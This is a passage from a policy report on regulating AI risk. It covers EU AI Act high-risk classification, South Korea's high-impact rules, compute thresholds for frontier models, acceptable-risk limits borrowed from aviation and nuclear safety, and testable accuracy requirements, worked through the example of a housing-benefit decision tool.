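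These conditions are usable for a tool with one fixed job, but harder to apply to a chatbot. A chatbot can be exempt if it points a caseworker to general legal provisions, but it is high-risk if it answers legal questions about a particular family's claim. The same model can do both, so its provider must either block questions about individual claims or accept the high-risk duties.

Exempt systems also carry some risk. The draft exempts the translation of applications because translation does not decide eligibility, but an error that turns "€900 a month" into "€900 a week" may well decide the claim. The European Commission accepts that a system can meet a condition even though certain risks remain, and it does not require a separate assessment of those risks.

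The provider decides for itself whether its system is exempt. It must write down its reasons before supplying the system and enter the system in an EU database, though the 2026 regulation shortened the entry. A market surveillance authority can ask for the written reasons, reclassify the system, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. These records let inspectors find exempt systems and check the providers' reasons.

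The classification guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline for the guidelines. *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gives the end of 2026 as the planned date for the final version. A provider relying on one of the draft's examples should check whether it is still in the final version.

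#### Safety components after the 2026 amendment

On the product route, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a *safety component* of one, and the product requires assessment by an outside body. The original definition of a safety component covered components with a "safety function" but did not explain that term. The European Parliament and Council thought this might make too many systems high-risk. Under their amendment, a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose, as the provider determines it, is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property.

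The amendment expressly excludes systems that serve only convenience, efficiency, performance and similar purposes unrelated to safety. In a gas boiler, for example, an AI component that detects leaks and shuts off the gas has a safety function, while one that learns when the family is at home and schedules the heating does not.

The harder case is a component that adjusts the burner. Its stated purpose is to save fuel, but a fault could fill the house with carbon monoxide. It still counts as a safety component, because the definition also includes any component whose failure endangers health and safety. An inspector therefore cannot rely on the provider's stated purpose alone and will need to see an analysis of what happens when the component fails.

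The same regulation moved machinery out of the main high-risk regime. The Commission must instead write matching AI requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other systems, the grace period for existing designs also covers copies sold later. A company that sells a single copy of a recruitment tool before the high-risk duties begin can keep selling it without meeting those duties, as long as the tool is unchanged. This gives companies a reason to release early and delay improvements.

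### How clearly firms can classify their systems

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it expected 5–15% of AI systems to be high-risk. In 2023, the German initiative appliedAI tested the draft rules on 106 systems used in company departments. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not decide on the other 40%. The high-risk share of the sample could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 58%. Many of the undecided cases involved critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement or product safety.

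The review is dated because it came before the final text of the exemption and three years before the draft guidelines, whose worked examples settle some of the questions. It also did not measure whether two teams would classify the same system alike. The Commission could test this at little cost by giving the same fifty descriptions to several providers and inspectors and publishing how often they agreed. If they agreed on benefit tools but disagreed on factory sensors, the Commission would know to add examples of factory sensors.

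A system's technical design gives little indication of which duties apply to it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compares common types of AI agent, meaning systems that carry out tasks in several steps using other software. Most share the same basic design, a language model that calls external tools. Yet an agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while one that answers customers' questions about their orders is usually subject only to transparency duties. The paper advises providers to start by listing what the agent does, what data it handles and whom it affects.

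### South Korea's definition of high-impact AI

South Korea combines a list with an impact test. As Eichen explains in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the first question under the government's guidelines is whether the system works in a listed field, such as energy, healthcare, transport, hiring or lending. The list also covers public bodies' decisions about who qualifies for public services. If the system falls within the list, the company must then assess whether it could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights, and document the result before deployment.

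The second step often depends on human review. A system usually does not count as high-impact if someone with proper authority substantively examines its output and makes the final decision, but it probably does if the reviewer merely signs off. The company must also consider how much the decision changes a person's rights and whether the harm is reversible. These factors vary by sector, and separate legislation sets the class for medical devices.

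The Korean approach gives an agency a good reason to employ real reviewers, but it also makes it harder to check which systems are covered. In the earlier example, caseworkers caught 150 of the tool's 200 wrongful refusals. Because that review looks substantive, South Korea might exempt the tool from its high-impact duties, even though 50 eligible families still lost their benefit. The EU would keep the tool within its rules and treat the caseworkers as a safeguard. The EU's approach seems better for benefits, because human review can get much worse when an office is busy, and the provider of an exempt tool would have no duty to notice.

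The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* criticised the definition of high-impact AI as still unclear after the government's draft decree of September 2025. The later guidelines address part of that criticism by setting out criteria for each sector. A company that is still unsure can ask the science ministry for confirmation, but the ministry's answer does not bind the courts. The ministry could make the boundary checkable by specifying evidence of substantive review, such as the time reviewers spend on each file and how many planted errors they catch.

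### Thresholds for the largest models

The Commission uses 10^23 operations as a guide to which general-purpose models come under the basic duties. Above 10^25, the Act presumes that a model poses *systemic risk*, which brings additional duties to assess and reduce severe harms. California, New York and South Korea set their thresholds at 10^26, ten times the Act's threshold for systemic risk.

| Law | Training computation | Company size |
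|---|---|---|
| EU, basic duties | About 10^23 operations | No threshold |
| EU, systemic risk | More than 10^25, or designation by the Commission | No threshold |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 | $500 million in annual revenue, for the main duties |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 10^26 | $500 million in annual revenue |
| South Korea, safety duties | At least 10^26, plus state-of-the-art technology and a potential for broad, significant impact | No threshold |

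South Korea requires a foreign company without an office there to appoint a local representative if it passes any one of three thresholds. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* gives these as about $662 million in total revenue, about $6.6 million in revenue from AI services, or a million daily users in the country.

#### A worked estimate

Outsiders often estimate training computation by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. *Parameters* are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and *tokens* are the words or pieces of words it learns from. The six comes from the operations needed for each token, which are about two per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to correct it.

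For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

This model's training compute is 3.6 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk but only 36% of the threshold in California, New York and South Korea. The developer could train it on up to about 41 trillion tokens before reaching that threshold, but on only about 4 trillion before reaching the EU's systemic risk threshold.

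The European Commission can set aside the EU's presumption if it accepts a provider's argument that a model above the threshold is not among the most advanced. Such an argument might well succeed, since Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has roughly the dimensions in this example and is now far behind the leading models. The Commission can also designate a smaller model that it is worried about. California's legislators considered letting the attorney general propose rules for smaller developers, but dropped the idea from the final law.

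#### What the estimate leaves out

The formula covers only *pretraining*, the first and traditionally largest stage. Developers then improve the model by other methods, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and learns from the successful attempts. They may also use a lot of computation to generate training data. California's law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold. If the developer in the example used another 6.4 × 10^25 operations on those stages, 1.8 times as many as on pretraining, the total would reach 10^26.

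The formula can also give too high a figure, because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. If the 400-billion-parameter model used 40 billion at a time, the estimate would fall to 3.6 × 10^24, below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. An inspector therefore needs the developer's records, including which parameters were active and what happened after pretraining.

These totals leave out two other kinds of computation that matter for safety. One is the computation a model uses after training to produce answers, since a model can often solve harder problems if it works longer on each one. The other is the computation used in the many failed experiments developers run before the final training run. A Michigan bill partly accounts for these by including a developer's total spending on computation over the previous year.

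The laws may also cover more models than public figures suggest. CSIS reports that by May 2026 the research group Epoch AI had identified only three models trained with more than 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The absence of Anthropic and Google from the top group seems more likely to reflect missing data than a lack of large models, since leading companies rarely publish how much computation they use for training.

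### The benefit tool under three laws

The answers for the benefit tool depend on exactly what it does. The table compares four versions under the EU's AI Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act and California's SB 53. The Korean column applies only the general criteria, and the sector guidelines could lead to a different result.

| What the tool does | EU | South Korea | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides claims by itself | High-risk | Probably high-impact | Not covered |
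| Recommends a decision, which a caseworker reviews in substance | High-risk | Usually not high-impact | Not covered |
| Flags claims for a fraud investigation | High-risk | Depends on how far officials rely on the flag | Not covered |
| Translates applications | Exempt, but registered | Probably not high-impact | Not covered |

In California the result is always the same, because SB 53 binds only the developers of frontier models. If the tool ran on such a model, the model's developer would have duties, but these concern catastrophes, such as an incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A wrongly refused housing claim is far too small to qualify. SB 53 therefore doesn't protect the family, though discrimination law may.

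### When duties move along the supply chain

An organisation that buys an AI system can become its provider under Article 25 of the AI Act. According to the European Commission, this happens when the organisation puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

Suppose the welfare agency buys an ordinary office chatbot and sets it up to recommend decisions on housing claims. The agency is now the provider of a high-risk system and must put it through a conformity assessment. The chatbot company stops being the provider of that system, but under the 2026 regulation it must still give the agency technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing.

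However, the company has no duty to help if it clearly stated that its chatbot must not be turned into a high-risk system. The agency would then have to give the inspector documents that it may be unable to obtain. Before repurposing any product, the agency should check for such a statement or, preferably, make the supplier's help a condition of the contract.

The earlier case is less clear. Caseworkers used the benefit tool's scores for fraud investigations, which the provider had not intended. The rule about a change of purpose, as worded, applies only to systems that were not already high-risk, and the benefit tool was already high-risk. The agency has breached its duty to follow the instructions for use, but it may not have become the provider unless it also altered the tool. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 and should include this case, because repurposing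 a high-risk system can do as much damage as repurposing an ordinary one.

Some systems change without anyone deciding to modify them. An agent that remembers past claims may gradually change which families it refuses. Nannini and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell when such drift becomes a substantial modification, and they conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. A provider can avoid part of the problem by specifying the changes it expects in the first conformity assessment, since those do not count as substantial modifications.

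South Korea splits duties more evenly between the developer and the company that uses the system to serve customers. According to Eichen, the company serving customers can adopt the developer's measures for risk management, explanations and user protection if it has not materially changed the system, but it remains responsible for its own human oversight and records. Fundamentally changing the system also gives it the developer's duties. Building a general-purpose model into a high-impact system counts as a fundamental change, so the provider of a Korean benefit tool could not leave those duties to the company that trained the underlying model.

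The two jurisdictions also measure changes to the largest models differently. South Korea's examples of a substantial modification include retraining at least a third of the parameters. Under the Commission's guidance on general-purpose models, the test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. A company that adjusts every parameter of a frontier model, using one ten-thousandth as much text as the original training, would meet the Korean threshold. But it would use only about 0.01% of the original computation, so under the EU's measure the original developer would remain the model's only provider.

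## How much risk is acceptable

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to reduce its risks until the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable". An inspector cannot check compliance without knowing how much risk may remain. In the earlier example, caseworkers who reviewed the benefit tool's refusals cut wrongful refusals from 2% of eligible families to 0.5%. A second reviewer might cut that to 0.3%, and a third to 0.25%. The inspector can confirm each figure but cannot tell whether the provider stopped reducing the risk too early.

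The Act does not state who judges whether the residual risk is acceptable, or by what measure. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 9 into a list of questions for providers, including how they define "acceptable residual risk". Two providers could both answer that question with levels of risk that differ by a factor of a hundred.

The provider must also eliminate or reduce risks as far as "technically feasible", which gives no stopping point either. For example, the provider could eliminate wrongful refusals by making the tool approve every application, which is technically feasible but would make the tool useless to the agency.

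The Commission's original 2021 proposal was even stricter. It required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" and did not mention cost. *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) traces this wording to medical device law. In 2010 the Commission objected to a risk management standard for medical devices that let manufacturers weigh the cost of a precaution against its benefit. After the standards body accepted the Commission's reading, the organisations that certify devices complained of uncertainty about "where to stop reducing risk". Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their cost calculations in a separate document. The stricter rule left inspectors with worse records because manufacturers still weighed costs but had a reason to hide it.

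Certifiers came to accept "state of the art" precautions as proof that a manufacturer had done enough. Fraser and Bello y Villarino think "state of the art" means little more than current good practice in the industry, and they expected the same for AI. They point to Google's announcement that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepts, to avoid falling behind OpenAI. If good practice means whatever the largest companies do, a commercial decision by one of them can change how much risk other companies' customers bear.

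### What the draft European standard requires

The May 2026 draft of prEN 18228 sets no acceptable levels and leaves providers to establish objective criteria of their own. The draft is for sale, and its free sample on iTeh Standards stops before the detailed clauses. The table of contents does show the main steps:

1. The provider's management adopts a policy for establishing the criteria.
2. The provider sets criteria for each residual risk, and a process for updating them.
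3. It sets separate criteria for the overall residual risk.
4. It writes a risk management plan and keeps the records in a file.
5. After taking protective measures, it evaluates each residual risk and then the overall one.

The separate criteria for overall risk are important because hazards that may each look acceptable can add up. If the benefit tool has 40 hazards and each causes wrongful refusals for 0.1% of eligible families, together they could affect up to 4% of those families.

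An inspector can check that the provider has a policy, a plan and a file, and that the provider set its criteria for acceptable risk before it saw the test results, but it is harder to check whether those criteria are good. The draft defines objective evidence as data that support the existence or truth of something, which fits an error rate better than a judgement about how many errors to accept.

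The draft, as reproduced by iTeh Standards, defines acceptable risk as the level of risk "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". This makes the provider's job harder, because a software company has no obvious way to find out what society's values are on wrongful refusals. One note in the draft describes consultation as useful for defining the criteria, and another lists who could speak for affected people, including advocacy groups and ombudspersons. To make the consultation checkable, a standard would have to require the provider to record whom it consulted, what limit they proposed and, if it chose a different limit, why.

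Two annexes cover the hardest parts. Annex C includes a section on setting criteria for interference with fundamental rights, and Annex D deals with the objective evidence for the criteria. Both are "informative", which means they offer advice and contain no requirements, so a provider could ignore them and still comply with the standard.

### Limits in other industries

Aviation has the best-known limit on acceptable risk. *AMJ 25.1309*, older guidance from Europe's aviation authorities, derives it from the accident record. Aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about 10% of these. The authorities reasoned that new designs should do no worse, so they allowed one serious accident from system failures per 10 million flight hours.

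That limit applies to the whole aircraft, so the engineer who designs the landing gear cannot use it directly. The International Federation of Airworthiness describes the next step, which is to assume that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, and to divide the allowance among them:

(1 in 10 million) ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion per flight hour

*AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), a circular from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, states that catastrophic failures must be "extremely improbable". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the corresponding figure as one in a billion per flight hour.

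The limit is less scientific than it looks. The Federation's account starts from four system-related accidents per 10 million hours and the European guidance starts from one, yet both arrive at the same limit. The count of 100 failure conditions is also a round number. The limit still works because each engineer gets a number for their own part of the aircraft, and because the authorities had enough data on accidents and flight hours to judge what was achievable.

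Nuclear regulators had far fewer accidents to count. According to *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* by Behrens and Özcan, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects operators to keep the frequency of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. A hundred reactors that only just met this limit would average one such accident a century, which is too rare to verify compliance by counting accidents. Operators instead calculate the frequency from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, which break often enough to count. This method is hard to apply to AI because a neural network has no comparable parts with known failure rates.

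British regulators sort risks into three bands. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable whatever its benefits, and one below the lower limit is broadly acceptable. If a risk falls between the two, the operator must reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning the operator may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, set out its figures for these limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). The HSE allows workers a higher risk than the public, partly because workers are paid for their jobs and have some choice about them.

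The closest precedent for AI is in the EU's 2022 rules on automated driving. A footnote gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. That would allow one death a year in a fleet of 5,000 vehicles that each drove 2,000 hours a year. Manufacturers may use another metric if they can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

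| Field | Limit | Who sets it | Data behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Each catastrophic failure condition: 1 in a billion per flight hour | Aviation authorities | Accidents per flight hour; failure rates of parts |
| Nuclear power, US | Core damage: 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Failure rates of parts, combined in a model of the plant |
| Nuclear power, UK | Death: unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million | Office for Nuclear Regulation | Safety analysis that each operator submits |
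| Workplaces, UK | Death: unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million for both | HSE | Records of deaths at work |
| Automated driving, EU | 1 death per 10 million hours, as a suggestion | European Commission suggests, manufacturer chooses | EU road accident statistics |

All five rows concern deaths or accidents that could easily lead to them. Someone usually notices and records a death, and flight hours or reactor-years measure the activity that produced it. By contrast, a family that wrongly loses its housing benefit may never appeal, and the agency may never learn that the family was eligible.

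### Who should set the level

#### The government

Behrens and Özcan compared nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and found that government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk and companies must prove that they meet it. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose the same order for AI. A public authority first sets the highest failure rate it will accept and the range of conditions under which the system must stay within it. A tester then samples the system's behaviour and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate. The system passes if this bound is no higher than the accepted rate.

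Like the critics of the EU's standards committee, they think setting such a limit is a value judgement that a public authority should make. They compare it to a speed limit, where society accepts some road deaths in return for faster travel but seldom states how many. Publishing the limit also lets the people affected challenge it before the system goes into use.

Levy and Perl give the example of an emergency braking system held to aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. The regulator and developer would divide this allowance among causes such as glare, scratched lenses and sensor noise, weighting each cause by how often a car encounters it. This is a proposal, and nobody has certified a real braking system this way. The limit is also based on aviation accidents, so a car regulator would need to start from road data instead.

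The lack of failure data is the biggest obstacle to government limits. Few agencies know how often their tools, or their staff, wrongly refuse benefits, so a minister who chose 0.1% or 1% today would largely be guessing. A limit that is too strict could keep a useful tool out of service, while a lax one would officially approve harm that a careful provider could have avoided. Levy and Perl add that if the authority describes the operating conditions badly, a system can pass a test that doesn't match its actual use. Their method also does not measure fairness, so the benefit tool could pass even if it refused families with irregular wages far more often than other families.

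A government could reduce the problem by setting a provisional limit, requiring agencies to recheck a random sample of refusals to estimate how many were wrong, and revising the limit after two years. The first limit would still be a guess, but it would be public and have a set date for revision.

#### The provider

The case for letting providers set the acceptable level of risk is that they know their systems, and the Act covers too many products for one authority to write every limit. Providers can also respond to a new use or precaution without waiting for the rules to change.

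Fraser and Bello y Villarino suggest judging how much risk is acceptable using four factors from negligence law: the likelihood of harm, its severity, the cost of precautions, and the effect of those precautions on the system's usefulness. They suggest the "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) standard as a possible compromise, since it lets a provider consider cost but gives more weight to safety.

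Suppose a wrongful refusal costs a family €3,000 on average, and an extra reviewer costs €50,000 a year. If the reviewer prevents 20 wrongful refusals a year, preventing each one costs €2,500, and ALARP clearly requires the reviewer. If the reviewer prevents only five, preventing each one costs €10,000, more than three times the family's loss. The provider and the inspector could easily disagree about whether that is grossly disproportionate. A regulator could settle the matter by publishing a factor, such as five or ten, and requiring any precaution that costs less than that many times the loss it prevents.

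The main weakness of this approach is that the provider saves money on precautions while other people suffer the harm. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) warn in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* of "risk hacking", in which a provider chooses the method of calculation that makes its system look safest. One way to do this is to choose which event to report the probability of. Imagine a tool that decides 10 million applications a year, wrongly refuses 1 in 10,000, and causes an eviction in 1 in 1,000 of those wrongful refusals. The probability that any one decision leads to an eviction is 1 in 10 million. But if the errors are independent, the probability of at least one eviction during the year is about 63%. Both figures are correct, but a provider would probably prefer to report the first.

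A provider can also benefit from missing data. If it follows up only a few cases and finds no harm, it may estimate the probability of harm as zero, although a cautious statistician would use an upper bound. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations. For the benefit tool, a standard could require the provider to report the risk per decision and per year, with an upper bound for each.

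Many companies avoid numbers by using a risk matrix, a grid that combines grades of severity and likelihood. Carnegie Endowment (2024) gives example scales from product safety in which "unlikely" means rare or remote and "possible" means likely to happen a few times during the system's lifetime. The tool above fits both descriptions, because an eviction is rare per decision but likely to happen several times over a few years. A matrix is therefore checkable only if its grades have numerical definitions that include the period they cover.

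Developers of frontier models mostly set thresholds for dangerous capabilities rather than for risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 0% for how it defined its risk tolerance.

#### Comparison with people

A regulator could instead require the tool to do at least as well as the people it replaces. The provider would then know when it had reduced risk enough, by a standard most people can understand. This rule would also avoid blocking a tool that makes some mistakes but fewer than an overworked benefits office.

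The rules on automated driving already use such a comparison. Under these rules, manufacturers should consider accident data and the performance of "competently and carefully driven manual vehicles". According to guidance from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), the suggested limit of one death per 10 million hours comes from aggregate accident data, which do not reflect careful driving. Those data include drunk and tired drivers, so a limit based on careful drivers would presumably be stricter. The JRC also allows manufacturers to compare injuries, collisions or the energy of impacts, as long as safety does not fall.

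The provider of the benefit tool would first need to know how well the caseworkers do. If the agency has never checked, it could give the same past applications to several experienced caseworkers and investigate the cases on which they disagree. This would take time, but the agency ought to have this data anyway.

The average error rate can also fall while the rate for one group rises. Suppose caseworkers wrongly refuse 150 of 10,000 eligible families, a rate of 1.5% for families with regular and irregular wages alike. A tool wrongly refuses only 120, but 60 of them are among the 1,000 families with irregular wages. The tool makes fewer errors overall, but the risk for families with irregular wages rises from 1.5% to 6%. The comparison between the tool and caseworkers should therefore be made separately for each group. A poor human record also should not permanently set the acceptable error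 rate for machines.

#### Bans on some outcomes

Some harms seem too serious to allow at any frequency. If a regulator multiplies severity by probability, an extremely severe but very unlikely harm can look minor. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act avoids this by considering severity first. For example, it generally prohibits police from using real-time facial recognition and similar remote identification in public spaces, however accurate the system is. Such a ban is easy to follow and check because nobody has to estimate a failure rate.

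But several bans still require estimates. The Act prohibits systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities only if they cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm, so someone must judge the likelihood. It bans emotion recognition at work except for medical and safety purposes, so a firm may still have to argue that its system serves one of those purposes.

A ban on an outcome is also different from a ban on a use. If a law stated that no eligible family may ever lose its home because of the benefit tool, no test could show in advance that the tool complied. The agency could be certain of complying only by giving up the tool or no longer refusing applications. Bans work better for things the provider controls directly. For instance, a law could prohibit the tool from sending refusals that no caseworker has approved, and an inspector could check the logs for violations.

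#### Rights and benefits

Cost-benefit comparisons become much harder when the harm is a violation of a right. Lost benefits and reviewers' salaries can both be measured in money, but free expression and equal treatment are hard to measure that way. In its impact assessment for the Act, the Commission concluded that the effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least in money. Courts do sometimes put a monetary value on rights violations. Gasiola and colleagues cite a case in which an EU court ordered the Commission to pay a man €400 for unlawfully transferring his personal data outside the EU.

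One proposal is to rank violations by severity without assigning each a numerical value. A ranking is useful, since most people would agree that an eviction is worse than a month's delay, but it does not show how many delays are as bad as one eviction. Suppose the tool gives 9,900 families an answer in two days instead of six weeks but wrongly refuses 100 others. The ranking does not show whether the faster answers justify the wrongful refusals, and the 100 families could reasonably object that faster service for other people does not compensate them.

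The draft standard counts any interference with a fundamental right as a harm, even if the person loses nothing or never finds out. It also distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit, from qualified rights, which the law allows others to limit under certain conditions. For an absolute right, the only defensible level of interference is zero. For a qualified right, the provider first needs to know whether the interference is lawful, because an unlawful interference is not acceptable just because it is rare.

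For the benefit tool, the most workable solution is probably for a public authority to set separate limits for serious and minor harms, starting from the caseworkers' measured record. The provider would then have to reduce risk below those limits as far as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and publish its reasons. Separate limits avoid the need to decide how many delays equal one eviction, but the authority still has to decide how many of each it will tolerate.

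### A worked example: from tolerated harm to a failure rate

An authority can turn a limit on serious harm into a failure rate for the tool. All the figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose that:

- the tool makes 10 million decisions a year;
- 1 in 1,000 wrongful refusals causes serious harm, such as an eviction;
- the authority tolerates one such harm a year on average.

One serious harm a year corresponds to 1,000 wrongful refusals. Spread over 10 million decisions, that is a maximum rate of 1 in 10,000. As a formula:

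permitted rate = tolerated harms per year ÷ (decisions per year × share of wrongful refusals that cause serious harm)

= 1 ÷ (10,000,000 × 0.001) = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Wrongful refusals allowed per year | Permitted rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 million decisions a year | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 million decisions a year | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
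| 1 in 100 wrongful refusals causes serious harm | 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 wrongful refusals causes serious harm | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Ten serious harms a year tolerated | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| One serious harm in ten years tolerated | 100 | 1 in 100,000 |

The tool from the earlier examples would far exceed the original limit. Suppose, as before, five in six applications come from eligible families, and the tool wrongly refuses 0.5% of these families even after caseworkers' review. At 10 million decisions a year, it would wrongly refuse about 42,000 families and cause about 42 serious harms.

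The agency knows how many decisions it makes, and the authority chooses how much harm to tolerate. The share of wrongful refusals that cause serious harm is much harder to establish. If it could be anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the permitted rate of wrongful refusals also varies by a factor of 100. At the assumed share, researchers would have to follow about 10,000 wrongly refused families to see even ten serious harms. Until they do, the authority should use a cautious estimate and publish it with the limit.

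The agency can also lower this share by paying families provisionally while they appeal. The share might then fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, and the formula would allow ten times as many wrongful refusals. The provider should state in its instructions that this higher rate is acceptable only while the agency makes these payments. The authority may also want a separate limit on wrongful refusals, since 10,000 families a year would still have to appeal for money they were owed.

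A provider could get around a limit on the yearly total by dividing the tool into ten regional versions, each with 1 million decisions and its own allowance of one serious harm a year. Each version could then wrongly refuse 1 in 1,000 applications, and together they would cause ten serious harms a year. The authority can prevent this by setting one national total and dividing it among the tools, much as the allowance in aviation is divided among failure conditions.

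Even so, a small agency that makes 100,000 decisions a year and is allowed one serious harm could wrongly refuse 1 in 100 applicants. A family applying there would face 100 times the risk in the original example. The authority therefore also needs to limit the risk to each applicant, much as the HSE limits a person's yearly risk of death.

Finally, the limit of one harm a year is an average. If the harms are independent, about a quarter of years will have two or more even when the tool exactly meets the limit, so an inspector cannot infer a breach from two evictions in a year. But software errors are often not independent. The tool makes about 27,000 decisions a day, and a faulty update that wrongly refused 4% of them would use up the year's allowance of 1,000 in one day. The authority should add a daily limit at which the agency must stop the tool and return to manual decisions.

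## Requirements that can be tested

Once an authority has decided how many wrongful refusals it will tolerate from the benefit tool, the provider has to show that the tool stays within that limit, and an inspector has to be able to repeat the check. The provider and the inspector can work from the same requirement only if it specifies seven things. The table shows what these could be for the benefit tool, in place of the AI Act's "appropriate level of accuracy", using illustrative figures.

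| Part | What it settles | Requirement for the benefit tool |
|---|---|---|
| Property | What the system must do or avoid | The tool does not refuse families who are entitled to housing benefit |
| Metric | How to measure the property | Wrongful refusals divided by eligible applications |
| Population | Which cases count | Eligible applications from the past 12 months, with separate results for families with regular and irregular wages |
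| Conditions | The state of the system and its surroundings | The version the agency will use, with documents as applicants really send them and no caseworker correcting the answers |
| Test method | How to choose the cases and find the right answers | A random sample of 4,000 families with regular wages and 1,000 with irregular wages; two caseworkers decide each case without seeing the tool's answer, and a third settles disagreements |
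| Pass level | Which result is good enough | A wrongful refusal rate below 1% in each group |
| Confidence | How sure the result must be | 95% in each group |

With these samples, the tool passes if it wrongly refuses at most 29 of the 4,000 families with regular wages and at most 4 of the 1,000 with irregular wages. A tool with a true rate of exactly 1% would wrongly refuse 40 and 10 on average, and would meet each limit by chance less than 5% of the time. The observed rate has to be lower in the smaller group (0.4% instead of about 0.7%) because chance affects the rate more in a small sample.

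If any row is missing, a provider can pass without building a better tool. If the rule doesn't state a population, the provider could test only typed applications from people with one employer. If it doesn't state a confidence level, the provider could test 50 families and report no errors, a result that a tool that wrongly refuses 2% of families would produce about 36% of the time. The rule also needs a limit on wrongful payments, or the provider could pass by approving everyone.

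### What "accuracy" leaves open

The Act fills in little more than the first row, and even there "accuracy" is a broad term. In the Commission's request to the standards bodies, it means the system's capability to perform its task, not the statistical measure of the same name.

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) follows a skin cancer detector through a typical evaluation to identify what a provider has to decide. It finds four choices that look technical but also determine which errors people will suffer: which metrics to use, how to balance them, which data to measure them on, and what score is sufficient.

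The paper's opening example is an app advertised as 99.8% accurate at detecting melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. If 2 people in 1,000 had melanoma, an app that told everyone they were healthy would miss every case and still be 99.8% accurate.

Combining several metrics into one score can hide the same problem. *Precision* is the share of flagged moles that are cancer, and *recall* is the share of cancers that the app flags. F1, a common combined score, weights them equally. An app with 90% precision and 60% recall scores 0.72, and so does one with 60% precision and 90% recall, although the first misses four cancers in ten and the second misses one in ten. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues therefore favour reporting such metrics separately.

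A less visible problem is that test data can include the right proportions of women and of dark-skinned patients but hardly any dark-skinned women. The benefit tool's provider could make the same mistake with disabled applicants who have irregular wages. The score a system needs also depends on what it is used for. An app that replaces a dermatologist's yearly check-up of high-risk patients has to score higher than one that gives the general population an extra check between visits to the doctor.

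Annex IV of the Act requires providers to list their metrics, justify them and report accuracy for relevant groups of people. An inspector can see the provider's reasons but has nothing to compare them with. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the planned European standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, to leave the four choices to providers. They share the Joint Research Centre's doubts about prescribing metrics and thresholds for every high-risk use.

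Despite those doubts, a threshold could work for one specific use, such as deciding housing benefit claims. Within one country, these claims follow the same eligibility rules, use similar forms and go wrong in similar ways, so an authority there could set the metric and pass level for every tool that decides them.

### Robustness to what?

Article 15 also requires an appropriate level of robustness. An international technical report on neural networks, which the European standards bodies adopted, describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances. No system can do that, so a provider has to guess which circumstances matter.

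Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, split the problem into which aspect of performance must stay stable and which changes it must withstand. Both depend on the use, the data and the type of model. To illustrate this, they compared two published studies of systems that look for disease in medical images. Both studies used the same general kind of neural network and measured how well the system separated sick from healthy cases before and after a disturbance.

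Researchers have tested medical image detectors against very different disturbances. Those testing a detector of kidney cancer in tissue slides used six kinds of attack, each at three strengths, that make small changes to an image to cause a wrong answer. Those testing a detector of tuberculosis in chest X-rays trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones, to see whether it still worked on a different population.

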